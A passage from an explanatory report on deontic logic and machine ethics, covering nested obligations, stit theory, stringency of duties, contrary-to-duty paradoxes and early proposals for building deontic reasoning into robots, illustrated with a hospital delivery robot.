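An order to deliver the medicine therefore entails permission to deliver it, because the negation-norm of that permission is an order not to deliver. Von Wright showed that the axioms of SDL are "normative tautologies" on these definitions. He argued that the complete system is "S4-like" if higher-order norms transmit a sovereign's will.

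S4 is a logic of necessity whose characteristic axiom is □p → □□p. The deontic counterpart is Op → OOp. S4 also contains □p → p, but no logic of obligation can include the counterpart, Op → p, which is presumably why the system is only *like* S4.

We can reconstruct the link between transmission and Op → OOp from the definitions. Suppose that an order to order p has p as its content, since p is what the sovereign ultimately wants. The negation-norm of OOp is then a permission whose content is ¬p. That permission contradicts Op, so Op entails OOp. The same reasoning in reverse shows that OOp entails Op.

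On von Wright's account, a manager with delegated power is free not to set a noon deadline. This optional deadline, which already counted against Op → OOp, is therefore also a problem for him if the outer O means that somebody must issue the rule. A defender could answer that the outer O expresses the board's backing for the deadline once it exists. That may well be what transmission means, but then OOp no longer describes a duty to make rules.

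### Whose duty it is

Suppose Fred ought to dance with Ginger. "Fred dances with Ginger" is equivalent to "Ginger dances with Fred", and SDL lets us swap equivalent sentences after the obligation operator O. It follows in SDL that Ginger ought to dance with Fred, although the customs of the evening may put the duty on Fred alone. Wansing's *Obligations, authorities, and history dependence* discusses this objection, which logicians attribute to Peter Geach.

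Hilpinen and McNamara describe a case that SDL can't express. Jeeves, a valet, must not bring it about either that his employer's teeth are brushed or that they are unbrushed, because the teeth are none of his business. The hospital robot could be under the same two prohibitions about a patient's window. If n is "the window is open", the prohibitions can't be written as O¬n and O¬¬n, because these contradict each other under axiom D. The weaker pair ¬On and ¬O¬n only makes it optional whether the window is open, which would also be true if the robot were free to open and shut it as it liked.

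The formulas need a way to negate the robot's action without negating its result. Logicians do this with an operator meaning "sees to it that", usually shortened to stit. The idea goes back to Anselm, who in the eleventh century examined the Latin for "to bring it about that" and where "not" can be placed in it. If [r: n] means "the robot sees to it that the window is open", the robot's two duties are O¬[r: n] and O¬[r: ¬n]. They are consistent, and the robot fulfils both by leaving the window alone.

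### How the operator works

Stit theory models time as a tree. At each moment several futures are open, and a history is one complete path through the tree. An agent's choice at a moment narrows the future to a group of histories but need not settle it completely.

The version that Wansing uses is deliberative stit, which Franz von Kutschera and John Horty proposed independently in the 1980s. [r: A] is true at a moment on a given history when two conditions hold:

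- A is true on every history that belongs to the choice the robot makes on that history.
- A is false on at least one history through the moment.

The robot's choice must guarantee A, and A must not have been inevitable. Suppose that at a quarter to twelve the robot can set off or stay in its dock:

```
sets off ---> h1   medicine on time
         ---> h2   lift jams, medicine late

stays    ---> h3   nurse brings medicine on time
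         ---> h4   medicine late
```

The medicine is on time in h1, but the robot has not seen to it, because setting off could also have led to h2, where the lift jams. If the lift can't jam, h2 is no longer possible and [r: m] is true on h1. If the nurse is also certain to bring the medicine whenever the robot stays, h4 is ruled out too. The medicine is then on time whatever the robot does, so [r: m] is false again.

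The first condition is strict. Few real robots can guarantee anything that depends on a lift, so an engineer has to decide which failures to leave out of the tree.

### Nested duties with agents

*Conditional obligation, deontic paradoxes, and the logic of agency* (Bartha 1993) uses this kind of stit to give a semantics for obligation. Its opening example is a scholar who must revise a joint paper if a colleague sends the draft. The scholar controls the revising but not the sending, and plain O(p → q) does not represent this difference.

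In 1995 Nuel Belnap and Bartha applied the approach to Marcus's highway sentence. They require an obligation operator to apply to a sentence about what some agent sees to, so "parking ought to be forbidden" is incomplete until someone adds who ought to forbid it. The operator itself can be defined in Anderson's way, using a constant S for a violation. Let □ mean "on every history through this moment":

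O[r: m] means □(¬[r: m] → S).

There is a violation if the robot does not see to it that the medicine arrives, however things go from here. Similarly, F[r: e], "the robot is forbidden to enter", means □([r: e] → S).

Take the sentence "the robot ought to see to it that it fulfils its duty", where the duty is to deliver the medicine. In this notation it becomes:

O[r: (O[r: m] → [r: m])]

This is the upholding principle with the robot named at every step, so a nurse can no longer fulfil it on the robot's behalf. But it adds nothing to the original duty. By the definition above, O[r: m] is either true on every history through the moment or false on all of them, so there are two cases to consider.

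1. The robot has the duty. Then the conditional O[r: m] → [r: m] is true exactly where the robot sees to the delivery. Seeing to the conditional is the same as seeing to the delivery, so the nested duty holds as well.
2. The robot does not have the duty. Then the conditional is true on every history, and nobody can see to something inevitable. An obligation to do so would make every history a violation. As long as some history is free of violations, there is no such obligation.

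So the robot ought to see to it that it fulfils its duty if and only if it has the duty. This equivalence holds only when the duty and the choice occur at the same moment. A robot that charges its battery at nine for a delivery at noon is preparing for a later duty, so the formula would need to refer to time to cover this case.

The result bears on whether a late robot has broken one duty or two. According to Wansing, the logician Mark Brown holds that obligations are identical if they have the same fulfilment conditions. By that standard, the robot has broken one duty. Wansing replies that we always pick out obligations by a description. "Deliver the medicine" and "do your duty" are different descriptions, so we could count two duties.

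The other sentence is "the maker ought to see to it that the robot is forbidden to enter". With k for the maker, the first attempt to formalize it is O[k: F[r: e]], which fails because it makes the maker's duty impossible to fulfil. F[r: e], too, is either true on every history through the moment or false on all of them. If it is true, the ban is inevitable and the maker can't see to it, and if it is false, there is no ban.

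One repair is to let the maker's choice now settle what is forbidden afterwards. With X for "at the next moment", the sentence is O[k: XF[r: e]], or written out in full:

□(¬[k: X□([r: e] → S)] → S)

There is a violation now if the maker does not see to it that, from the next moment, entering brings a violation. Both violations are written S, although the inner one would be the robot's and the outer one the maker's.

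### Wansing's simplification

In 1998 Wansing proposed doing without a separate obligation operator. Somebody imposes an obligation, and imposing is something an agent sees to, so stit can do the work of O. Each agent also gets its own violation constant. S_r is true where the robot has done wrong, and S_k where the maker has. The basic form is:

[a: ¬A → S_b], meaning "a obligates b to see to it that A".

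An authority, a, makes a choice which guarantees that b is in the wrong if A is false. If b is a robot, r, and A is m, meaning that the medicine arrives, the choice guarantees ¬m → S_r. This puts the robot in the wrong only if the medicine fails to arrive, so a nurse could fulfil the robot's duty by delivering it. Replacing A with [r: m], meaning that the robot brings about the delivery, requires the robot to act.

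"The maker forbids the robot to enter" is now [k: [r: e] → S_r]. If a regulator, g, is the source of the maker's duty, Marcus's kind of sentence becomes:

[g: ¬[k: [r: e] → S_r] → S_k]

The regulator sees to it that the maker is in the wrong unless the maker sees to it that the robot is in the wrong if it enters. X is unnecessary because the maker's ban depends on the maker's choice and so is not settled in advance. OOp → Op also fails, as it should, because if the maker ignores the regulator and the robot enters, the maker has done wrong but the robot has not necessarily done wrong.

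For the robot's duty to fulfil its duty, suppose the ward, w, gives the delivery order and the maker gives the standing order to obey it. Abbreviate the ward's order, [w: ¬[r: m] → S_r], as D. Then the maker's order is:

[k: ¬[r: (D → [r: m])] → S_r]

This formula is not redundant, since whether D is true depends on what the ward chooses. But it requires more than the English sentence does. In stit theory agents choose independently, so no choice by the robot can prevent the ward from giving the order at the same moment. If the ward might give it, the robot can guarantee "if ordered, I deliver" only by delivering, whether or not the order comes. A real robot would wait to see whether the order came, and the formula can represent this only if it puts the ward's choice before the robot's.

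Deliberative stit also covers only present choices, and if the hospital issued a rule last year, nobody is choosing it now. Wansing's form therefore fits the act of imposing a duty better than a duty already in place.

Wansing also embraces the consequence that an agent's obligations can depend on the future. Suppose the hospital orders the robot to clear the corridor now if an emergency patient arrives in the next minute, and to stay put now if none does. On histories where the patient arrives, the robot is obligated to move, and on the others to stay. That seems right as a verdict given afterwards, but it doesn't help the robot, which has to choose before the minute is up.

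Requiring an authority for every obligation is also a substantive view of ethics. Wansing allows the authority to be a community of moral philosophers who agree on a theory. But someone who thinks cruelty would be wrong whatever any community had chosen can't express that view in this form.

Adding stit to the sentence after O doesn't always settle whose duty it is, though. In *The Onus in 'Ought'*, Almotahari and Rabern consider a principle from ancient Greek ethics, that one ought to be wronged by another person rather than wrong them. If the principle holds for Ann, the worlds where Bob wrongs Ann must rank above those where Ann wrongs Bob. If it also holds for Bob, the order must be reversed, so no single ranking can satisfy both. Almotahari and Rabern show that writing "Ann sees to it" and "Bob sees to it" inside the formula doesn't remove the contradiction, because O still ranks worlds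 without regard to whose ought it is.

They conclude that either "ought" is ambiguous or its meaning has to start from personal obligation. Wansing's separate constants are already a step towards the latter. "If Ann wrongs Bob, Ann is in the wrong" and "if Bob wrongs Ann, Bob is in the wrong" don't conflict, since neither requires ranking the two outcomes.

### Rules that govern rules

Organisations usually nest whole sets of obligations rather than single ones. A hospital's rules must comply with national law, which must in turn respect treaties. In *Governing Governance*, King (2016) built a formal framework, PARAGon, for checking such arrangements. The lowest-level rules regulate what people and machines do, while higher-level rules regulate what the rules below them may impose, usually in more abstract terms.

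The levels often use different vocabularies, and King connects them with "counts-as" rules, an idea from the philosopher John Searle. These rules have the form "A counts as B in context C". For example, a piece of paper with certain symbols counts as money in the European Union.

Suppose a hospital rule requires its robot to film every delivery it makes, while a data protection law forbids rules that require unfair use of personal data. The law does not mention robots or cameras, but on a ward, filming a patient who has not consented counts as unfair use of personal data. The hospital's rule therefore violates the law on the ward, where it requires such filming, though it is harmless in an empty service corridor.

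Under King's test, lower-level rules are non-compliant if, in some social context, they impose something that a higher-level rule forbids them to impose. The test does not depend on whether the robot has filmed anybody. If the robot refused to film, it would break the hospital's rule, but that would not make the rule any more lawful.

PARAGon also searches for the smallest set of counts-as rules to add, delete or modify that would restore compliance, while keeping the design close to what its designers intended. In the example, this would favour adding an exception for patients who have not consented, rather than dropping the filming rule. Other parts of the framework cover when a change of rules takes legal effect, as when a government's vote counts as enacting a new rule. King developed the framework for networks of sensors with many different owners, where a small set of common rules was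 to govern the rules each owner wrote.

A non-compliant rule can't be described without contradiction in a logic that has a single O and accepts Op → OOp. Let f be "the robot films". The hospital has made filming obligatory, so Of is true. The law forbids making it obligatory, so O¬Of is true. From Of and the axiom we get OOf, but axiom D rules out having both OOf and O¬Of. Von Wright's 1963 chapter avoids this by placing an invalid norm outside the system whose authority the norm's issuer defied. In symbols, that means using one O for the hospital and another for the law. This removes the contradiction, but the robot is still subject to both the hospital's rules and the law.

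## Stringency: how binding an obligation is, and how logics express it

When the hospital orders its robot to film every delivery and the law forbids the filming, somebody has to decide which obligation is more binding. Stringency, or how binding an obligation is, can mean either strictness, which is allowing no exceptions, or weight, which is prevailing over other obligations in a conflict. An obligation can have one without the other. A hospital could require its robots to dim their lights on every visit to the chapel and still regard a lapse as trivial. The obligation to deliver medicine matters far more, but it has exceptions, such as a fire alarm.

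### A phrase without a fixed definition

"Stringency assumption" sounds like a technical term for an assumption about how binding obligations are, but it has no fixed definition in deontic logic or robot ethics. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics*, try to formalise a robot's moral reasoning using Arthur Prior's logic of time, and they manage without the phrase. They do discuss two principles that could reasonably go by that name. Without their symbols for time, and with ◇ for "it is possible that", the principles are:

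- The Kantian principle: Op → ◇p. If something is obligatory, it is possible.
- The Hintikka principle: ¬◇p → O¬p. If something is impossible, it is prohibited.

The Kantian principle, which the Anderson-Kanger reduction also implies, limits how strict an obligation can be. The Hintikka principle is stronger and, when added to SDL, implies the Kantian principle. If p is impossible, the Hintikka principle makes ¬p obligatory, and axiom D then rules out Op.

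The Hintikka principle also has the odd implication that once a robot has delayed so long that it can no longer reach the ward by noon, it is obligated to arrive late. A program that rewarded every fulfilled obligation would then reward the robot for a delay it had caused. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm regard it as an open question which principles of this kind a robot's logic should include.

### Strictness

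Three other formulas are candidates for an assumption about strictness. The box □ again means "it is necessary that".

| Formula | In words | What it adds to SDL |
|---|---|---|
| O(Op → p) | It ought to be that obligations are fulfilled. | No ideal alternative contains a broken duty. |
| Op → OOp | Whatever is obligatory ought to be obligatory. | Every actual duty is also a duty in the ideal alternatives. |
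| Op → □Op | Whatever is obligatory could not have failed to be obligatory. | Every actual duty is also a duty in all possible worlds. |

The upholding principle differs from the other two when somebody can waive a promise. Suppose the robot has promised a nurse to bring the medicine by noon. In one of the ideal alternatives, the nurse releases the robot from its promise at ten and carries the medicine up herself. The medicine arrives on time and nobody has done anything wrong, but the delivery is no longer obligatory in that world.

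The upholding principle allows this, but Op → OOp doesn't, because it would make the delivery obligatory even after the waiver. Op → □Op also fails, and would fail even if promises could never be waived, because the nurse might never have asked for the medicine.

A defender of Op → OOp can answer that the example misdescribes the duty. On this view, the robot's duty is to deliver the medicine *unless the nurse waives the delivery*, and that duty is still in force after the waiver. This reply works only if the engineer writes every legitimate excuse into the duty in advance. "Deliver by noon" would have to become "deliver by noon unless the nurse cancels, the doctor changes the prescription, the patient leaves…", and that list is as likely to be incomplete as a list of duties.

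Op → □Op is the most demanding of the three if we also accept the Hintikka principle. Substituting ¬p for p in that principle gives □p → Op, which means that whatever is necessary is obligatory. Substituting Op for p in this formula gives □Op → OOp, so Op → □Op implies Op → OOp.

It also implies the upholding principle if possibility is symmetric, meaning that if v is possible from w, then w is possible from v. Worlds that are possible from each other then have the same obligations and the same ideal alternatives. The Hintikka principle guarantees that a world's ideal alternatives are possible from it, so each of them is ideal by its own standard, as the upholding principle requires.

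Op → OOp does not imply the upholding principle. A counterexample has worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with arrows from each world to every later one but not to itself. The arrows are transitive, so Op → OOp holds. If p is false only at world 1, then p is obligatory at world 1, because it is true at every later world, but the duty is broken there. World 1 is an ideal alternative of world 0, so the upholding principle fails at world 0.

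On a milder reading, available in stit theory, the box means "on every history through this moment". Op → □Op then means that if the robot has a duty now, it has that duty now however the future turns out. Belnap and Bartha's definition of obligation guarantees this, but Wansing's does not, because he lets a present duty depend on whether an emergency patient arrives in the next minute. Waivers are compatible with this reading, since a release at ten does not change what was obligatory at nine. The nurse's waiver does refute the separate claim that a duty, once in force, stays in force.

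None of these formulas compares one obligation with another. Even if the chapel rule holds in every possible world, the robot should still leave its lights on when a visitor collapses there.

### Ross's prima facie duties

Weight became a central topic in ethics through the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross (not Alf Ross, known for the paradox about posting or burning a letter). In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) asked whether any general character makes right acts right. His utilitarian opponents assumed that producing the most good does. Ross thought that several features of an act count for or against it, and that each gives us what he called a prima facie duty.

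The lecture notes *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory* quote Ross's definition of a prima facie duty. An act is a prima facie duty if it would be a "duty proper" were it not also of another kind that matters morally. For example, keeping a promise is a duty proper as long as nothing else of moral importance is at stake. When several prima facie duties apply, the agent has to study the situation until one seems "more incumbent than any other". Ross added that this verdict is only ever a considered opinion.

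Ross's usual list has seven duties: fidelity (which includes keeping promises), reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, non-maleficence and self-improvement. He wrote of their "comparative stringency", using the word in the sense of weight, and denied that there are general rules for estimating it. At most there are rules of thumb, for example that avoiding harm usually comes before doing good.

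If each of two kinds of duty can override the other, it is unclear what it means to call one more binding. People should break a trivial promise to save a life, for example, so fidelity doesn't always override beneficence. Calling fidelity more binding could mean that people should keep a promise even when breaking it would do *slightly* more good, but the agent would still have to decide what counts as slight.

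SDL can't express Ross's distinction between prima facie duties and duties proper. Suppose the robot has to make two deliveries at noon on different floors and can't make both, so Op, Oq and ¬◇(p & q) are all true. In SDL, Op and Oq imply O(p & q). By the Kantian principle, p & q is then possible, which contradicts the third formula. So in SDL with the Kantian principle, the robot can't have both duties. Ross would agree about duties proper but say that both prima facie duties remain. A logician can represent this by keeping the prima facie duties in a separate list and using O only for the duties that survive the conflict.

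### Ranked norms

One way to find the survivors is to rank the list. A simple rule works as follows:

1. Take the duties in order, starting with the highest.
2. Keep a duty if the robot can fulfil it together with every duty kept so far. Otherwise skip it.
3. Count p as obligatory if p is true in every possible outcome where the robot fulfils all the duties it has kept.

Take the home-care robot from Calinescu and colleagues' example, whose smoke rule and consent rule conflict. Let its list be:

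1. Call within two minutes of a smoke alarm.
2. Do not call for four minutes if the person refuses.
3. Tell the person what is happening.

The alarm sounds one minute after the person has refused. The robot keeps the first duty. It skips the second, since it can't wait out the remaining three minutes and call within two minutes. It keeps the third, because it can call and explain itself at the same time. So it ought to call and ought to tell the person. It has no duty to flood the kitchen, since it can do everything required with the taps off. The duty to respect the refusal stays on the list of prima facie duties, where it could support a later duty to apologise.

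Swapping the first two duties in the ranking reverses the decision, so the outcome depends on who ranks them and why. Some systems give priority to the more specific rule, so a rule for smoke alarms in the kitchen would override a rule for smoke alarms in general. That doesn't help here, because neither "the smoke alarm sounds" nor "the person refuses" is a special case of the other.

A logic can also tolerate a conflict without ranking the obligations. When a robot must call and must not call, SDL weakens "call" to "call or flood the kitchen", then combines that with "do not call" to derive an obligation to flood the kitchen. Van der Torre and Tan block this by dividing inference into two phases. The program first combines obligations that are consistent with each other, and only then weakens the results. If the robot must call or send a text and must not call, the program can still conclude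 that it must send a text. But it can't derive the obligation to flood the kitchen, because that requires weakening "call" before combining. Deciding whether to call still requires a ranking or some other way to resolve the conflict.

In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright objects to working around conflicts, at least between legal duties, drawing on Kant's philosophy of law, which requires enforceable laws to be consistent and precise. On this view, a logic should expose the conflict so that people can qualify the duties explicitly. For example, the refusal rule would become "do not call for four minutes if the person refuses, unless a smoke alarm sounds".

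The advantage is that anyone who reads the rule can see what the robot will do without consulting a ranking. But the work grows quickly as rules are added. Nine rules make 36 pairs, and three rules can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. A ranking settles even unforeseen conflicts, though perhaps not in the way people would have wanted.

### The Andersons' duty scores

Another limitation of a ranking is that a higher duty defeats any number of lower ones. If delivering the medicine ranks first, the robot must do it even when that means neglecting a hundred smaller tasks. With numerical weights, enough smaller tasks can together outweigh the delivery.

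Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen proposed a numerical scheme for machines in 2004. According to Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, who quote the rule, it starts from a utilitarian calculation that multiplies an outcome's intensity, duration and probability to get its value. The scheme replaces the single value for pleasure with the sum of up to seven values, one for each of Ross's duties relevant to the action.

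Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot can stay with a distressed patient or leave to deliver medicine as promised. Staying serves beneficence, with intensity 2, duration 3 and probability 0.5, which multiply to 3. It also breaks the promise, so fidelity has intensity −4, duration 1 and probability 0.9, which multiply to −3.6. The total for staying is −0.6. If leaving has the same values with the signs reversed, its total is 0.6 and the robot leaves. If the engineer had set the intensity of beneficence at 3 instead of 2, staying would have scored 0.9 and the robot would have stayed.

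Somebody therefore has to justify the numbers. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm report that the scheme relies on John Rawls's "reflective equilibrium", in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, criticise the Andersons' approach for depending on intuitions, which conflict. They also find its account of when to respect somebody's autonomy unsatisfactory.

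Hooker and Kim start from the idea that an action has reasons, so a plan of action has the form "if these reasons apply, do this", like a machine instruction. They derive ethical principles from the formal properties that reasons need to be coherent. This avoids the conflict of intuitions. But a plan either passes or fails a coherence test, so the test is closer to strictness than to weight, and it is less clear how it would help a robot choose the lesser of two wrongs.

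Prior objected to ethics by calculation for a different reason. He thought the idea of "total consequences" makes no sense, because what happens later depends on the choices of many free agents. For example, whether the robot's absence harms the patient depends on whether a nurse decides to look in. We can estimate the probability that the nurse will do so in the next ten minutes, but such estimates become less credible over longer periods. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm similarly recommend formal moral reasoning only for limited domains and periods of time.

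They also describe a scene from the film *I, Robot* (2004), in which a robot rescues a detective from a river and lets a twelve-year-old girl drown, because the detective was more likely to survive. The detective is sure that a human would have tried to save the girl. Multiplying intensity, duration and probability need not give the film's result, because the detective's greater chance of survival counts for him, but the girl's longer future could count for her. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm conclude that any formal system will have unacceptable consequences in some situation, but a film scene can't establish such a general claim. They concede that humans also have to revise their principles when new cases come up.

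### What a duty to uphold duties weighs

Once duties have weights, a duty to uphold other duties needs a weight too. The following example is invented for this report.

A robot must break either one duty of weight 3, such as delivering medicine, or two duties of weight 1, such as returning a wheelchair and emptying a bin. It chooses the option that breaks duties with the lower total weight. The two small duties have a total weight of 2, which is less than 3, so the robot delivers the medicine.

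Now add, for each duty, a duty to uphold it. Whoever breaks a duty also breaks the duty to uphold it, so each breach has an extra cost. If every upholding duty has the same flat weight c, the totals change as follows:

| The robot breaks | Without upholding duties | Flat weight c | Inherited weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the two duties of weight 1 | 2 | 2 + 2c | 4 |
| the one duty of weight 3 | 3 | 3 + c | 6 |

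The two flat totals are equal when c is 1. When c is greater than 1, breaking the two small duties has the higher total, so the robot returns the wheelchair, empties the bin and leaves the patient without medicine. With c at 2, for example, the totals are 6 and 5. If each upholding duty instead inherits the weight of the duty it upholds, both original totals double and the original decision stays the same.

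A flat weight adds the same amount, c, for each breach. As c grows, the weights of the original duties matter less, until the robot minimises the number of duties it breaks. That number depends on how the engineer divides up the duties. If the engineer splits "deliver the medicine" into "carry the medicine to the ward" and "hand it to the nurse", with weight 1.5 each, missing the delivery has a total weight of 3 + 2c instead of 3 + c. The robot then goes back to delivering the medicine, whatever c is. Splitting a duty makes no difference to the result if the weights are inherited.

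Even a small c can reverse the decision if the program also adds duties to uphold the upholding duties, and so on. With n levels, the costs are 2 + 2nc and 3 + nc, so c = 0.1 is enough once there are eleven levels. In SDL with the upholding principle, the levels after the first are only longer ways of writing the same obligation, so a program that adds a cost for each level is counting formulas rather than distinct obligations.

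There is some case for a fixed penalty, because people may rely on a robot to do whatever it has undertaken, and each breach damages that trust, even a breach over a bin. But reliability is then a separate duty with its own weight, and the designer should ask how much a bin really contributes to it. It seems more natural for the bare duty to do one's duty to inherit its stringency from the underlying duty. Ross treated the duty to obey the law similarly, as a compound that gets its force from gratitude, fidelity and beneficence. Mark Brown's view would go further. It treats obligations with the same fulfilment conditions as identical, so the extra penalty would be zero.

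### Chisholm's four sentences

Whichever duty the robot breaks, it then has to decide what to do about it. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm used four sentences about a man and his neighbours to show that SDL has trouble with this. Let g be "he goes to help them" and t be "he tells them he is coming".

1. He ought to go. Og
2. It ought to be that he tells them he is coming if he goes. O(g → t)
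3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. ¬g → O¬t
4. He does not go. ¬g

The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the rest. But the first two formulas imply Ot by axiom K, the last two imply O¬t, and axiom D rules out having both.

In SDL, rewriting either conditional to match the form of the other removes the contradiction, but the four sentences are then no longer independent. If we write the third sentence as O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from Og, because g entails ¬g → ¬t. If we write the second sentence as g → Ot, it follows from ¬g.

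The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives a version of the paradox with dates. On Monday you ought to keep your promise to see a friend on Friday. It ought to be that if you keep it, you do not apologise on Saturday. If you don't keep it, you ought to apologise on Saturday. In fact, you don't keep it. The dates suggest a solution, since by Saturday nobody can keep Friday's promise, and the duties that presupposed keeping it may have lapsed. But some breaches and their remedies happen at the same time. For example, a robot ought not to be in the sterile room, but if it is, it ought to have its cover on, and both duties apply while it is in the room.

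Many logicians have therefore introduced a conditional obligation, O(q | p), meaning "q is obligatory given p". One way to interpret it is to rank the worlds and check whether q is true in all the best worlds where p is true. In Chisholm's case, the best worlds are those where the man goes and tells his neighbours, and the next best are those where he stays at home and says nothing. Then Og, O(t | g) and O(¬t | ¬g) are all true, and they remain consistent when he stays at home.

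The upholding principle can't determine which of the worlds with a broken duty is best, because it only excludes such worlds from the ideal alternatives.

A conditional duty also has to become an actual one, or we can't conclude that the man should keep quiet. According to Jaap Hage, the puzzle mixes reasoning about what is ideally the case with reasoning about what somebody should actually do. Hage doubted that one logic could do both unless it kept them in separate parts.

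### The Carmo-Jones conditions

José Carmo and Andrew Jones attempted such a combination in 1997 and revised it several times, most recently in 2022. They work with contexts, which are sets of possible worlds. A context might contain all the worlds where the man stays at home. For each context, their theory determines which propositions are obligatory in it. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, lists the conditions they have proposed, which amount to this:

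- (a) Nothing impossible is obligatory.
- (b) Whether something is obligatory in a context depends only on the worlds in that context.
- (c) If two things are obligatory in a context, so is their combination. A weaker version adds "provided the combination is possible there".
- (d) If q is obligatory in a context, then in any wider context it is obligatory that q be true if the narrower context obtains.
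- (e) What is obligatory in a context stays obligatory in any narrower context where it is still possible.
- (f) What is obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in the context that joins them.
- (g) If q is obligatory in a context and r is obligatory given q, then q and r together are obligatory in the original context, provided they are possible there.

Condition (e) is an assumption about strictness, since it keeps a duty in force as long as anybody can still fulfil it. It causes problems when combined with the other conditions, although it sounds reasonable on its own.

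Kjos-Hanssen (2017) proved in *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* that conditions (b), (d) and (e) together make unrelated things obligatory after a breach. Let m be "the medicine arrives by noon" and f be "the kitchen floods", and suppose each can be true or false independently of the other.

1. The medicine's arrival, m, is obligatory in the context of all worlds.
2. Narrow the context to the worlds where m is true or f is false. It is still possible for m to be true, so by (e) it is still obligatory.
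3. Widen the context to all worlds again. By (d), "if m is true or f is false, then m is true" is obligatory. That is equivalent to "m or f".
4. Now narrow the context to the worlds where the medicine is late. "m or f" is still possible there, because the kitchen might flood, so by (e) it is obligatory.
5. In those worlds m is false, so "m or f" is true exactly when f is. By (b), f is obligatory.

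So if the medicine is late, the kitchen ought to flood, a conclusion Kjos-Hanssen calls "patently absurd". The derived obligation "m or f" comes from Alf Ross's paradox, where it seemed harmless as long as the robot could still satisfy it by delivering the medicine. Here it remains after the original duty has lapsed, and only a flood can then satisfy it.

Kjos-Hanssen had found a similar problem in 1996, and Carmo and Jones responded by weakening (c). Their change does not affect this proof, which does not use (c).

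Another anomaly in the 2026 paper follows from (b), (e) and (f), without (d). A student can get an A, B, C, D or F. Given that the grade is an A or a B, it ought to be an A. Given that it is a C or a D, it ought to be a C. Condition (b) lets us restate both obligations as "it ought to be an A or a C", since the first context excludes a C and the second excludes an A. By (f), the grade ought to be an A or a C given that it is an A, B, C or D. If an A is out of reach, the context narrows to B, C and D. Getting "an A or a C" is still possible, so by (e) it is still obligatory. The only way left to do that is to get a C, so a student who can't get an A ought to get a C rather than a B.

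For the hospital robot, the four grades are arriving on time, ten minutes late, an hour late and never. The same reasoning implies that a robot which misses the noon deadline ought to arrive an hour late rather than ten minutes late. This is a serious defect in a logic meant to determine what to do after a breach.

Kjos-Hanssen used the proof assistant Lean to check the result and a theorem about the strongest version of the 1997 system, which has conditions (a) to (e) and the original (c). With finitely many worlds, that system allows only three kinds of model. In the first, there are no obligations. In the second, the only obligations are those that hold automatically in their context. In the third, one world is forbidden and the only real obligation is to avoid it. An engineer using this system could therefore rule out only one complete course of events, specified in every detail.

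Ranking the outcomes from best to worst avoids the anomaly about grades. B is the best outcome among B, C and D, and "an A or a C" is false if the grade is B, so it isn't obligatory in that context. The ranking satisfies (b) and (f) but violates (e), which suggests that (e) is the condition to give up or weaken.

Kjos-Hanssen's earlier paper proposes a way to weaken it. Each context has a set of ideal worlds. If a narrower context still contains some of them, exactly those are its ideal worlds. If it contains none, the standard has to drop, and the condition leaves open which of the remaining worlds become ideal. The idea is that "standards of perfection should only be relaxed when absolutely necessary". While the robot can still arrive by noon, it must. If it is still on its way at one minute past noon, the standard has to drop, and if the ranking puts arriving ten minutes late above arriving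 an hour late, the robot should hurry.

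## Deontic logic applied to robots, 2002 to 2015

Between 2002 and 2015, several researchers proposed building deontic logic into machines. Their systems are now outdated. Most were designed when no machine could work from rules in plain English, and the best-known example has two imaginary robots with one choice each. But anyone who wanted a working program had to answer questions that logicians could leave open, such as what makes a robot do what it ought to do.

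### Obligation, action and knowledge

Van den Hoven and Lokhorst (2002), in *Deontic Logic and Computer-Supported Computer Ethics*, started from disputes about privacy, intellectual property and access to information. Claims in these disputes tend to combine an obligation or permission with an action and somebody's knowledge. For example, a hospital ought to see to it that its patients know their test results. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst therefore combined deontic logic with stit and with epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, and called the result DEAL (deontic, epistemic and action logic).

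Let KₐA mean "a knows that A" and BₐA mean "a believes that A", and let ∀x mean "for everybody, x". Three of their example formulas are:

- O(KₐA → ∀x KₓA). It ought to be that everybody knows A if a does.
- O[a: ∀x KₓA]. Agent a ought to see to it that everybody knows A. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst call this an "information responsibility".
- [a: ∀x(Fx → BₓOA)]. Agent a sees to it that everybody who is F believes that A is obligatory.

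None of these has one O inside another, and none expresses a duty to keep oneself or anybody else able to meet duties. The third formula comes closest. If F means "works on this ward" and A means "the medicine arrives by noon", putting O in front of the formula gives a duty to make the staff believe there is a noon deadline. DEAL allows this nested obligation, although van den Hoven and Lokhorst don't write it down. Using K instead of B would be safer, because people can know of a deadline only if it exists.

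DEAL also limits what a duty towards other people's duties could require. Van den Hoven and Lokhorst note a postulate of stit theory that no agent can see to it that a different agent sees to something. If the robot counts as an agent, its maker can't see to it that the robot delivers the medicine, and so couldn't fulfil a duty to do that. The maker can still see to it that the robot has a charged battery and a correct map.

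Van den Hoven's *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development* describes, in prose rather than formal logic, a "meta-task responsibility", a higher-order responsibility to see to it that one can adequately fulfil one's lower-order responsibilities. It applies to IT professionals and to people who use their systems. For example, a nurse who relies on a dosage program may have no time to check its advice at the bedside, so the nurse has to find out beforehand when the program can be trusted.

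This is the hospital robot's standing duty applied to people. Like the robot's duty, it could mean either Op → OCp or O(Op → Cp), where C means "can". DEAL can't express either because it has no operator for ability.

Van den Hoven and Lokhorst cited existing theorem provers for modal logic as evidence that a working system could be built, but they did not build one. They admitted that these programs were about as appealing to the general user as the Internet had been in 1985.

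### Only what the robot can prove permissible

In 2005 Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello proposed that robots should perform only those actions that they can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, set out the method:

1. People choose an ethical code, which may mix theories. A hospital could use a utilitarian rule for doses of painkillers and a stricter one for mercy killing.
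2. Logicians write the code in a deontic logic. They add general truths about time and action, and particular facts such as the hospital's floor plan.
3. Programmers encode the logic's axioms and rules of inference, so that a computer can search for proofs.
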